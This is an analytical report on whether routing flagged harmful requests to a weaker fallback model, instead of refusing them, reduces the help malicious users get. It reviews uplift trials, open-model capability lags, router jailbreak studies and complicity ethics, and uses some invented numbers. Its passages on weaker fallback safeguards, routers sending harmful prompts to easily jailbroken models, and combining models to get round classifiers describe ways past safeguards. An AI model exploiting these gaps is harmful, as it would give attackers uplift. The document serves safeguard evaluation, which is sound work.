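If a fallback model makes a mistake, a malicious expert may be able to use the rest of the answer to correct it. If the primary model withholds a detail instead, the expert has nothing to correct, but may still be able to work out the detail themselves. Rewording the request may also get the primary model to supply the detail, but it cannot give a fallback model an ability it lacks.

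Harm scales like OpenAI's may work reasonably well for answers that withhold detail, because a grader can see how specific an answer is. For a fallback model's answer, someone must also check whether it is correct. Otherwise a long, detailed answer that would never work could get a high harm rating, while a correct hint that is enough for an expert gets a low one.

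## What do trials with people show, and what would a direct test need?

Researchers can measure uplift directly by giving some people an AI model, giving others only the internet, and comparing how many in each group complete the same task. Most of the published trials concern biology. They provide some evidence about how much a model helps people beyond what they can find online, but almost none about whether people get further with a fallback model than they would after a refusal.

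### The largest laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest trial in a physical laboratory, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and the researchers kept the tasks separate so that nobody could combine them into anything dangerous.

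The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. Everyone had to work out the method and choose the right materials without a protocol. The staff who measured the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four people with models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) did. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if the models had doubled the odds of success, so the result does not show that the models were useless.

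The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers then pooled all five tasks and estimated that a person with models would be about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a reduction of a quarter to more than a doubling. The researchers added this analysis after the main one proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than a planned result.

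People with models also got further before they failed. Their completion rate was higher at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but for DNA assembly they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

We can learn little from these results about the fallback models in use today. The participants had models such as Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 5, which now answers Fable's flagged biology requests, came out about a year after the trial, so the upper limit of 2.62 does not apply to it. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. A newer model may well make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, but it may be no better at teaching the manual skills that participants learned from videos.

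### Larger effects on a screen

Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift with models from the same period, but their participants did all the work on a computer. Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The researchers describe novices with access as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

Only 57 people took part. Ten without a science background alternated between working with and without models, and 47 with programming experience usually did one task each. On one of the eight sets of tasks, people with models did no better than people without them. Everyone on that set had received the key scientific paper, so there was less left for a model to find. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result hard to interpret.

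*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about one time in four. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the results do not show what either group could have done alone.

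There is even less human evidence in cybersecurity. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one IT professional who was new to hacking competitions and used an AI system to take part in them. The AI system seemed to help with strategy, but a study of one skilled person without a control group cannot measure uplift.

### Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5

AI developers have published few trials of their own. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one by Anthropic and none by six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing a plan, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

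For Mythos 5, Anthropic reported three exercises, all of which produced written work:

| Exercise | Participants | Group without AI | Grading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Ten chemists with PhDs, working alone | Three of the ten | External experts, with an uplift rubric | Mostly moderate uplift |
| Biology scenario | Five teams of three | None reported | External experts, with the same rubric | Moderate to high uplift on most steps, but critical gaps in every plan |
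| Crop disease | Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI | None reported | Independent experts | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |

Only the chemistry exercise had a control group, which consisted of three chemists working without the model. Anthropic says the seven chemists with the model showed significant uplift over this group, but does not give the scores.

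The crop disease result described earlier could be due to chance. If the six teams had finished in random order, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. The exercise also doesn't show how the generalists would have done without the model. The teams had 16 hours, and the graders estimated that their work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. That suggests a large gain in speed, but the exercise didn't measure it.

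In the chemistry and biology scenario trials, participants used an early version of Mythos 5 from which Anthropic had removed the training to refuse harmful requests. The trials therefore tested the primary model without safeguards, and no participant used a fallback model for comparison.

### Trials of stronger and weaker models

Two of Anthropic's earlier trials compare models. In a post quoted by AI for Less Suffering, the company wrote that people with Claude 4 models, "especially Claude Opus 4", produced much better plans than people with only the internet. Sonnet 4, the weaker of the two Claude 4 models, therefore apparently gave some uplift, but less than Opus 4.

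The closest published comparison to a handoff is in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

| Model | Participants | Days over which they worked | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
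| Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |

Protocols written by people with Mythos Preview contained 2.3 fewer critical failures on average than those written by people with Opus 4.6, which suggests that switching to a weaker model would reduce the quality of the help. But even the best protocol from each group contained two critical failures, so none would have worked as written. The stronger model's advantage would matter to someone who could correct the remaining mistakes.

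The difference is also uncertain. The group with Opus 4.5 did better than the group with the newer Opus 4.6, perhaps because it had an extra day. If a change in conditions or ordinary variation between groups can shift the average by one failure, a difference of 2.3 failures between groups of ten and twelve people is only moderate evidence.

None of these trials compares a refusal with a fallback. Most removed the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards in place, but they assigned nobody to receive refusals, and about 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards.

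### A trial with four arms

A direct test would randomly assign people to four groups, or arms, and give them all the same task:

| Arm | What participants can use |
|---|---|
| Internet only | Search engines, videos and publications, but no AI |
| Refusal | The internet and the primary model, with a hard block on flagged requests |
| Fallback | The internet and the primary model, with flagged requests going to the fallback model |
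| Primary model | The internet and the primary model, with no blocks |

The last three arms must use the same primary model for requests that the classifier does not flag, so that they differ only in what happens after a flag.

In an invented example, 5% of people succeed with only the internet, 6% with refusals, 8% with the fallback and 10% with the unrestricted primary model. The unrestricted model therefore raises the success rate by 5 percentage points over the internet alone. The fallback prevents 2 of those points, or 40% of the uplift, and refusals prevent 4, or 80%, so the success rate is 2 points higher with the fallback than with refusals. People in the refusal arm do slightly better than those with only the internet because the primary model still helps with requests that the classifier misses or has no reason to flag.

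Paid volunteers are a poor guide to how many malicious users give up after a refusal, because they have a harmless goal and a reason to keep working. Researchers could let participants stop early on full pay and count how many do so in each arm, but someone who wants to cause harm may be much more persistent. So the trial would mainly measure the chance of success for people who keep trying.

### How many people would it take?

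For two arms with success rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation is:

people per arm ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (its power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm if it is not. For success rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 432 people. A slightly more exact version gives 435.

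Four arms of that size need 1,740 people, more than eleven times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. Their participants each had 156 hours of laboratory sessions. With sessions of the same total length per person, the larger trial would need about 270,000 hours of participants' time.

Even that would only be enough to distinguish the internet from the unrestricted primary model in the invented example. The two comparisons that involve the fallback need far more people, because the differences are smaller:

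| Comparison | Invented success rates | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Internet and primary model | 5% and 10% | 435 |
| Refusal and fallback | 6% and 8% | About 2,550 |
| Fallback and primary model | 8% and 10% | About 3,210 |
| Two arms on an easier task | 20% and 40% | 82 |

The number of people a trial needs depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. Success doubles in both the first and last rows, but the easier task needs less than a fifth as many people. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which called for about 75 people per arm. Those rates were too high, as were the 12% and 27% that experts and experienced forecasters predicted. A pilot large enough to estimate the success rate would be a sensible first step.

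Counting completed steps would also help, since someone who fails the last step still provides data on the earlier ones. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. A four-arm trial could then show which segments the fallback model helps with and which only the primary model does.

They also argue that uplift studies should not pursue statistical power, because people and circumstances vary too much, and that detailed observation is more useful. While preparing their own study, they noticed that an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Observation of this kind can explain why an answer helped or failed. But watching ten people cannot establish whether a fallback removes most of the uplift, as a developer might claim, because that requires measuring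 the size of the effect.

### Choosing the task

The task has to be a harmless proxy for a dangerous one. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that it should resemble what a malicious user would do and that very few people should be able to complete it without AI. Their own task was too easy, while Hong and colleagues' core sequence was so hard that almost everyone failed with or without a model. A test of fallback needs tasks of intermediate difficulty.

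The classifier may not flag a harmless proxy task, which is a problem earlier trials did not have. If it flags nothing, the refusal, fallback and primary arms are all the same. The developer would have to adjust the classifier to treat the proxy like the dangerous version. Researchers should check those settings on a separate set of requests before the trial, since a classifier that catches every proxy request would make both safeguards look better than they are.

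### Judging the results

Where possible, researchers should test whether the result works, as Hong and colleagues did with laboratory instruments, because expert grading is less reliable. Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 that human grading made the scores on one set of biology questions unreliable. At least two experts should therefore grade each plan without knowing which arm of the trial it came from.

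It is difficult to hide a participant's trial arm from graders when the work is written. Zhang and colleagues found that people with access to models gave longer answers and used step-by-step lists more often, so an experienced grader might guess who had AI help. Putting every plan into the same format before grading would remove some of these clues.

Participants' own ratings of uplift are no substitute for measuring it. In the laboratory trial, participants with models became less convinced over the weeks that the models had helped them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

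### Access to other AI systems

Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices and network. Four of the 76 people in that group still reported occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Keeping a control group away from AI for weeks will become harder as more people use it routinely.

In a four-arm trial, the baseline also depends on what researchers block. If people in the refusal arm can open the fallback model in another window, as Anthropic's customers can, their results may almost match the fallback arm's. If researchers block other models, they would instead measure how much the fallback's answers contribute when people cannot get them elsewhere. Researchers could test both conditions by giving a random half of each arm access to other AI systems, but each comparison would then have half as many people.

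### From paper to the laboratory

A participant in a written trial can produce a protocol in 16 hours, about a tenth of the time that Hong and colleagues' participants had in the laboratory. But Anthropic warns that there is a large gap between having even a perfect protocol and carrying it out. In the laboratory trial, participants with a model requested their first materials sooner than those without one, but they were no more likely to request the right materials.

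Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that many benchmarks test little practical laboratory knowledge, so they do not close this gap. Researchers could start with a large written trial to find the steps on which the primary and fallback models differ, then test only those steps in a laboratory. A difference found in the written trial might disappear in the laboratory if people are held back by a lack of manual skill. It might also grow if the weaker model's mistakes only become apparent when someone follows its instructions.

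A first trial would be easier to run in cybersecurity. Participants could attack a simulated network, software could score each attempt, and a session might take hours instead of weeks. Recruiting several hundred people per arm would still be expensive, but it would be realistic. Anthropic's primary and fallback models also differ widely in their ability to build finished attacks, so a trial would have a better chance of detecting any difference in what people achieve with them.

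## Does harmful information still reach users through the second model?

Some harmful information does still reach users through the second model. If a classifier flags a harmful request and the fallback model answers it, a malicious user has received help from the developer's own system. People disagree about whether that help gives the user anything they couldn't have had anyway.

A handoff to Opus 4.8 arguably gives an intruder no new help, because Anthropic's customers can already use that model directly. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards, which still apply after a handoff. Even if Anthropic stopped selling it, the intruder could use a rival's model or download an open one.

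For some requests, but not all, Anthropic considers whether other models could give the same help. In its July post, Anthropic called it beneficial for Fable 5 to find and fix a vulnerability that many widely available models could also find. But it wants Fable's classifiers to block every request for ransomware, spyware or sabotage of power and water systems, because attackers gain far more from such help than defenders do. That rule has no exception for help that a rival's model would give.

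### How far behind are open models?

Open models are the hardest part of the case to answer because their developers cannot withdraw them or stop users from removing safeguards. How much these models raise the baseline depends on how far they trail the best closed models.

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its findings, gives a lag of about three months for October 2025 and, on a separate cybersecurity index, six to seven months for October 2026.

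In July 2026, the UK institute AISI ran its own cybersecurity tests on the open-weight models GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. GLM-5.2 was further behind on simulated network attacks, which require planning and carrying out many steps.

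| What the test covered | Date | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Simulated network attacks | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap was narrowing on AISI's tests. The October figure comes from a different index, so it does not show that the gap has widened again.

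The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched on the short tasks included GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI began rerouting that model's flagged cybersecurity requests in February, and by June anyone could download a model about as good at this kind of work. For those tasks, the rerouting could have denied a capable intruder the stronger model's help for about four months.

Open models are also cheaper. AISI put the cost of one long attempt at a simulated network attack at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an intruder could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

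These lags compare open models with the best closed ones. But a flagged user gets the fallback model, and the fallback's help adds nothing once open models match it, even if they are still far behind the primary model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) directly compares that open model with two Claude models that had their classifiers switched off. On ExploitBench, the Chrome test, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

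If these scores are treated as a rough guide to a user's chances of success, a handoff from Mythos Preview to Opus 4.8 would remove 33% of the uplift for a user who could do nothing without a model, and 53% for a user who already had GLM-5.2. The fallback looks safer when open models are counted, but in this comparison it still leaves almost half of the uplift.

The margin soon shrank. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release openly. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same round. Kimi K3 did not achieve the test's most serious result, running the attacker's own code, on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. But it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

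By late October, an open model could build complete attacks under at least some conditions. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. An intruder who wanted that kind of attack might have had little need for Opus 4.8.

There is less evidence about biology. AISI warns that its results can't be used to draw conclusions about other fields. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but did not check whether the answers were correct. On GPQA Diamond, the set of harmless science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, so general scientific knowledge at the fallback model's level is freely available. Neither institute's results establish whether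 an open model could replace the fallback in a dangerous biological project.

### The fallback model's own safeguards

A flagged user still has to get past the second model's protections, but by Anthropic's own account these are weaker than the first model's. At Fable 5's launch, the company reported that an outside partner had sent several models harmful cybersecurity requests, some combined with public jailbreaks. Fable 5 complied with none of the single-message requests and was more robust than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The automated attack described earlier also succeeded far more often against Opus 4.8 than against Fable 5.

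Models older than these may have no such barrier. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.6 lacks blocking safeguards for cybersecurity. Opus 4.6 was not among the fallback destinations Anthropic listed in October, but it shows the risk of choosing a fallback only because it is less capable, since an older model may also be more likely to comply with harmful requests.

A weaker model may need less protection, because residual uplift depends on how good the fallback model's answers are as well as how often it answers. In the 12%, 5% and 2% example, a fallback model that refused half of the harmful requests it received would reduce the average residual uplift from 3 points to 1.5.

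But the primary model might also have refused. Suppose it would have refused 90% of these requests without a classifier (another invented number). Its average uplift would have been 1 point, because one request in ten would have gained the full 10 points. Switching to a fallback model that refuses only half of the requests would then give malicious users more help than staying with the primary model. Developers use classifiers because determined users can often get around a model's refusals, so the primary model might not keep refusing 90% of their requests for long. It could keep doing so for casual users, though, and in their case a poorly protected fallback could be worse than no handoff.

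Some experimental evidence shows harmful requests reaching poorly protected models, although it comes from systems that switch models to save money. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) tested three open-source routers that chose between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, a small model they describe as easily jailbroken. Two of the routers sent 92% and 96% of a set of harmful prompts to Mistral-7B, and the third sent 52%.

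The routers seemed to sort requests by subject. They sent almost all the simple arithmetic and programming questions to GPT-4o, although the smaller model could have answered them equally well. Nobody had designed the routers as safeguards, and Mistral-7B is far less capable than Opus 4.8, so the percentages do not apply to Anthropic's system. But they do show that a switching system can unintentionally lower protection, and a developer who tested each model separately would miss this.

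### The developer's own choice

When Anthropic defends a handoff on the ground that the user could have asked Opus 4.8 anyway, it relies on its own decision to sell Opus 4.8. Anthropic can reverse that decision, whereas it can't control on its own whether a rival's model or an open model is available.

Withdrawing Opus 4.8 would deprive many legitimate customers of a useful model to stop a few malicious ones, which is a good reason to keep selling it. But Anthropic could keep selling it and still block particular kinds of help on every model, as it already does for known biological weapons. Anthropic could therefore decide separately which categories of request to block.

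Opus 5 may give the same answer, with the same effect, whether a request is handed off from Fable 5 or sent to it directly. After a handoff, however, the developer knows that a classifier has flagged the request as possibly harmful. The developer does not have that warning when a customer goes straight to Opus 5, the weaker model, because Fable 5's broad biology classifiers do not screen those requests.

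Another objection is that an automatic handoff makes the weaker help easier to get. The user does not have to know which model would answer or copy the conversation across, and the second model may continue a partial answer from the first. This saves a determined intruder perhaps a minute, but it matters more for someone acting on impulse, who might have stopped at a refusal.

However, starting with the primary model can leave more evidence. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of business customers' traffic on models of this class, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. An intruder who reaches Opus 4.8 through Fable 5 leaves a flagged request in those records, while the rule does not cover requests sent directly to Opus 4.8. If Anthropic uses the records well, the handoff could help it catch people it would have missed if they had gone directly to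 Opus 4.8.

As Brown and colleagues found, a user may combine help from several models, so judging each answer alone can understate the total.

### When every developer cites the others

The availability argument becomes less reassuring when every company uses it, because the baseline then rises with each release.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people each attempt a break-in. Without help from a model, 2% of them, or 20 people, succeed. If five companies sell models that raise the success rate to 12%, 120 succeed. Any one of the companies could stop helping without preventing any break-ins, because the intruders would use the other four companies' models. Each company's marginal uplift is therefore zero, although the five together are responsible for 100 extra break-ins.

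Anthropic's rule for finding vulnerabilities permits more searches whenever a rival releases a better model. If open models stay four to seven months behind, a search that Anthropic blocks today may count as routine within a year, even though the flaw could do just as much damage.

Anthropic defends the rule by arguing that making vulnerabilities easier to find helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to repair. Its Log4Shell example partly supports this, because the scanners that removed the uplift from finding that flaw also show defenders which systems to fix. But uplift can also fall to zero because attackers have many sources of equally good help, and then the danger may be greater than ever. Marginal uplift is zero in both situations, but the total number of successful attacks distinguishes them.

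AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a period in which defenders can prepare. A handoff that keeps the strongest help away from intruders for only four months can still be useful if companies repair their systems in that time, but it achieves much less if they don't.

One way to limit the rising baseline is to count only help that nobody can withdraw. The baseline would include open weights, because their release is permanent, but not closed models, because their developers can block a category of request or suspend a model altogether, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. This would stop companies from using one another's current policies as an excuse. However, a company that does this alone may turn away legitimate users while malicious ones succeed with a rival's product. A shared standard would remove much of that problem. Anthropic has called for common rules, written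 into regulation and applied equally to all developers of the most advanced models.

### Outcome and responsibility

The uplift formulas measure whether an answer changes the outcome, not whether the developer is responsible for giving it. If the residual uplift is zero, the break-in would have been just as likely without the answer, but it may still have been wrong to help.

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams (1973) describes George, a chemist who badly needs work but opposes chemical and biological weapons. George hears of a job in a laboratory that studies them. If he declines, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. Judged by results alone, George should accept. Williams rejected this conclusion because he thought people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. On this view, a developer cannot justify a harmful answer just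 by pointing out that a rival would have given a better one.

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover (1975) questioned whether a wish to keep one's own hands clean could justify making things worse for other people. His doubt has some force when applied to fallback, because a refusal that prevents no harm but leaves a chemist or a software maintainer without help might do little except make the developer feel better about itself.

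Glover argued, however, that small contributions can still be harmful. He imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat, each with a plate of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one bean from each plate, no villager can notice the loss caused by any one bandit, but all the villagers go without lunch. In Glover's view, each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm. A developer whose model raises the baseline by an amount too small to measure is in a similar position to one of the bandits.

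In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two gunmen who shoot the same victim at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed, so the victim would have died even if one of them had not fired. Parfit concluded that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The five companies in the break-in example fit this description well. The argument is weaker if an open model already gives the same help, because the companies could not prevent the harm even if all five stopped.

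Unlike the bandits and the gunmen, a developer does not intend harm. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters for complicity, which is responsibility for one's part in someone else's wrongdoing. Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) bases it mainly on intentional participation in what a group does, regardless of how much difference one's own part makes. A developer does not share the intruder's aim, so this account gives little reason to call the developer an accomplice. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) sets a lower bar. In their view, contributing to a wrong can be enough if one knows, or should know, that one is doing so. Blame then varies with factors such as the seriousness of the wrong and the importance of the contribution.

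By that standard, much depends on what the developer learns from a flag. In an invented example, one request in 100,000 might be malicious overall, but one in 100 among those that a classifier flags. The developer would then know that some of the people it passes to the fallback model intend harm, but not which ones, and 99% of them would be innocent. It would know more than a shop selling a kitchen knife to an ordinary customer, but much less than a shop selling one to a customer who has just said he plans to kill someone.

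Lepora and Goodin also argue that complicity can be justified, as it may be when aid workers feed refugees in a camp that killers control, knowing that some of the food will go to the killers. A developer could similarly defend a fallback by accepting some responsibility for the help that reaches intruders and pointing to the many legitimate users who benefit. This defence is more demanding than the claim that the help was available anyway, because the developer must show that the benefits are large and that it has done what it reasonably can to keep the harm small.

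### Who should check the claim?

Claims about availability often come from the company that gains if people believe them, as in the Amazon case. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and said that Fable 5 offered "no such unique offensive capabilities" because of its safeguards. The two statements are consistent, but the first helps a company sell a model and the second helps it when a government is deciding whether to restrict one, so outsiders have reason to want both checked.

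A rival developer's claims about its own model are no substitute for independent testing. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. When CAISI tested the model on its own unpublished programming problems, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had relied on Z.ai's description to argue that programming help at Opus 4.8's level was already free, it would have overstated the help people could get elsewhere.

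Private testing organisations are more independent, but Fable 5's classifiers limit what they can check. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some also withheld their own questions because Anthropic would have kept a copy for 30 days. A leak would be a serious loss for an evaluator, since later models might learn the answers.

Government institutes are currently better placed to test availability claims. CAISI and AISI have made the comparison these claims require by testing closed models with the classifiers switched off and running open models on the same tasks. They separately found GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6 at cybersecurity, although AISI's finding applies to the short tasks. The institutes are not disinterested, however. CAISI belongs to the government that imposed the export controls on Fable 5, and it evaluates Chinese models that compete with American ones. Agreement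 between institutes in two countries is therefore stronger evidence than a finding from either alone.

Anthropic promised in June to give government partners earlier access to its models and safeguards so that they can test both before a broad release. But a claim that some output was available elsewhere usually comes after release and concerns a particular incident. To check it, an outside evaluator would need the exact prompts and outputs, shared in confidence if they are dangerous. The evaluator should choose the comparison models in advance and give each the same hints and number of attempts. Each model's normal safeguards should stay on, since ordinary users can't get an output that the model refuses to give.

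The result should include a date, because a company's claim that an answer was freely available could be false when the user received the answer but true by the time anyone checks. For example, GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench in July, but Kimi K3 had closed much of that gap by the end of the month.

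## When is refusing better than falling back?

Refusing a flagged request is the better choice when the harm it prevents is greater than the value it takes from legitimate users. A rough comparison needs four quantities:

- p is the share of flagged requests that are malicious.
- B is the value of the weaker answer to a legitimate user, in dollars.
- D is how much the weaker answer adds to a malicious user's chance of success, compared with a refusal.
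- H is the harm that a success would cause, in dollars. It has to include deaths and injuries, which means putting a price on them.

Falling back is better when:

(1 − p) × B > p × D × H

The left side is the average benefit to legitimate users per flagged request, and the right side is the average harm. Solving for H gives the level of harm at which the two choices are equally good:

break-even H = (1 − p) × B ÷ (p × D)

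Suppose, with invented numbers, that one flagged request in 1,000 is malicious (p = 0.001), the weaker answer is worth $5 to a legitimate user (B = $5), and it raises a malicious user's chance of success by one in 10,000 (D = 0.0001). Out of 1,000 flagged requests, 999 come from legitimate users, who gain $4,995 in total. The expected harm from the one malicious request equals that benefit if a success would do about $50 million in damage. The developer should refuse if a success would do more damage than that, and otherwise fall back.

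### Routine and catastrophic harms

If a successful break-in costs its victim $1 million, the same numbers give an expected harm of $100 per 1,000 flagged requests. That is far less than the $4,995 benefit, so falling back is better. If a success instead started an epidemic that cost $1 trillion, the expected harm would be $100 million, and falling back would be better only if D were below about one in 200 million.

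This is a good reason to hard-block help with known biological weapons, as Anthropic does, while letting a weaker model answer routine cybersecurity questions. No trial could show that D is as low as one in 200 million. For the worst harms, a developer should refuse unless it has a strong argument that the fallback model cannot help at all.

It is harder to decide between refusing and falling back for dual-use biology. In its August post on biology safeguards, Anthropic wrote that misuse of Fable in this field could be catastrophic, yet it passes these requests to Opus 5. The formula can support that choice if malicious users are very rare and the answers are valuable. Suppose one flagged request in a million is malicious and the weaker answer is worth $50 to a biologist. Even if the harm were $1 trillion, falling back would be better than refusing as long as D stayed below one in 20,000.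 Anthropic's post gives no estimates of these numbers.

The formula also equates a tiny chance of an epidemic with a small, certain loss. Many people would accept a larger loss to avoid that risk, and most of the epidemic's victims would not have received the useful answers. Both points favour refusing some requests whose harm is slightly below the break-even level.

### How uncertain are p and D?

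The break-even harm changes enormously within the range of plausible values. This table keeps B at $5, and all of its numbers are invented:

| Share of flagged requests that are malicious | D = 1 in 100 | D = 1 in 10,000 | D = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $50,000 | $5 million | $500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500,000 | $50 million | $5 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $50 million | $5 billion | $500 billion |

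Even a developer with good records may not know p. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic identified about 35 potentially concerning research efforts over 30 days. Anthropic could not be certain whether the people behind them intended harm, and the people in its five published case studies were working scientists. Anywhere from none to all of the 35 efforts could therefore have been malicious, and Anthropic may have missed others.

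The value of p also depends on the classifier. With a wider safety margin, the classifier flags more requests, and most of the extra ones are harmless, so p falls even if the number of malicious users stays the same.

D has not been measured directly, because none of the trials described earlier compares a fallback with a refusal. In the break-in example, the fallback raises the intruder's chance from 2% to 5%. That makes D 0.03, 300 times the value in the $50 million example, and lowers the break-even harm to about $170,000.

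Both B and D are lower if legitimate and malicious users alike could have asked the weaker model directly. A developer who argues that D is almost zero for this reason should therefore lower B too. If 95% of both groups would have gone to the weaker model after a refusal, B and D both fall by 95% and the break-even harm does not change. This availability favours fallback only if malicious users are more likely than legitimate ones to seek out the other model. That seems plausible for determined attackers but less so for people acting on impulse.

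B also varies a lot between users. When Vals AI counted Fable 5's refusals as failures instead of using the fallback's answers, the model's score on the company's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell by almost 38 percentage points, as described earlier. The fallback therefore matters much more to customers who work in science than to most others.

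### A wider safety margin

So far, the comparison has taken the set of flagged requests as given. An indirect argument for fallback is that it lets the developer flag more requests.

Suppose the primary model's answer is worth $6 to a legitimate user and the fallback's answer is worth $5. Wrongly flagging a harmless request then costs the user $6 if the system refuses and $1 if it falls back. Falling back therefore lets the developer flag six times as many harmless requests at the same total cost to legitimate users. The developer can then widen the safety margin so that fewer harmful requests reach the primary model.

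A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic explains that many jailbreaks unblock only one specific behaviour. With a wide margin, a minor jailbreak may only get the user an answer to a request that was probably harmless anyway, while the most dangerous requests stay blocked.

But the fallback model also answers harmful requests that a narrower classifier would have refused. If a refusal removes all of the uplift, a wide margin with fallback beats a narrow margin with refusal only when:

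catch rate with the wide margin × share of uplift removed > catch rate with the narrow margin

The catch rate is the percentage of harmful requests that the classifier flags. In the break-in example, the fallback removes 70% of the uplift. This table combines that example's chances of success (12%, 5% and 2%) with invented catch rates:

| System | Harmful requests caught | Intruder's average chance of success |
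|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin, refusal | 60% | 6.0% |
| Wide margin, fallback | 95% | 5.4% |
| Narrow margin with a better classifier, refusal | 80% | 4.0% |
| Refusal for the most suspicious requests, fallback for the rest | 60% refused and 35% passed on | 3.6% |

The wide margin with fallback does better than the first system and worse than the third. If only the primary model can do the task, falling back removes all of the uplift, so any increase in the catch rate helps. If the fallback model can do the task equally well, widening the margin does not reduce uplift.

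The last system gives the best result. It refuses the requests that even a narrow classifier would catch and uses the fallback only for the additional ones that a broader classifier catches. The indirect argument is therefore a good reason to use fallback in the safety margin, but not to let a second model answer requests that already look clearly harmful.

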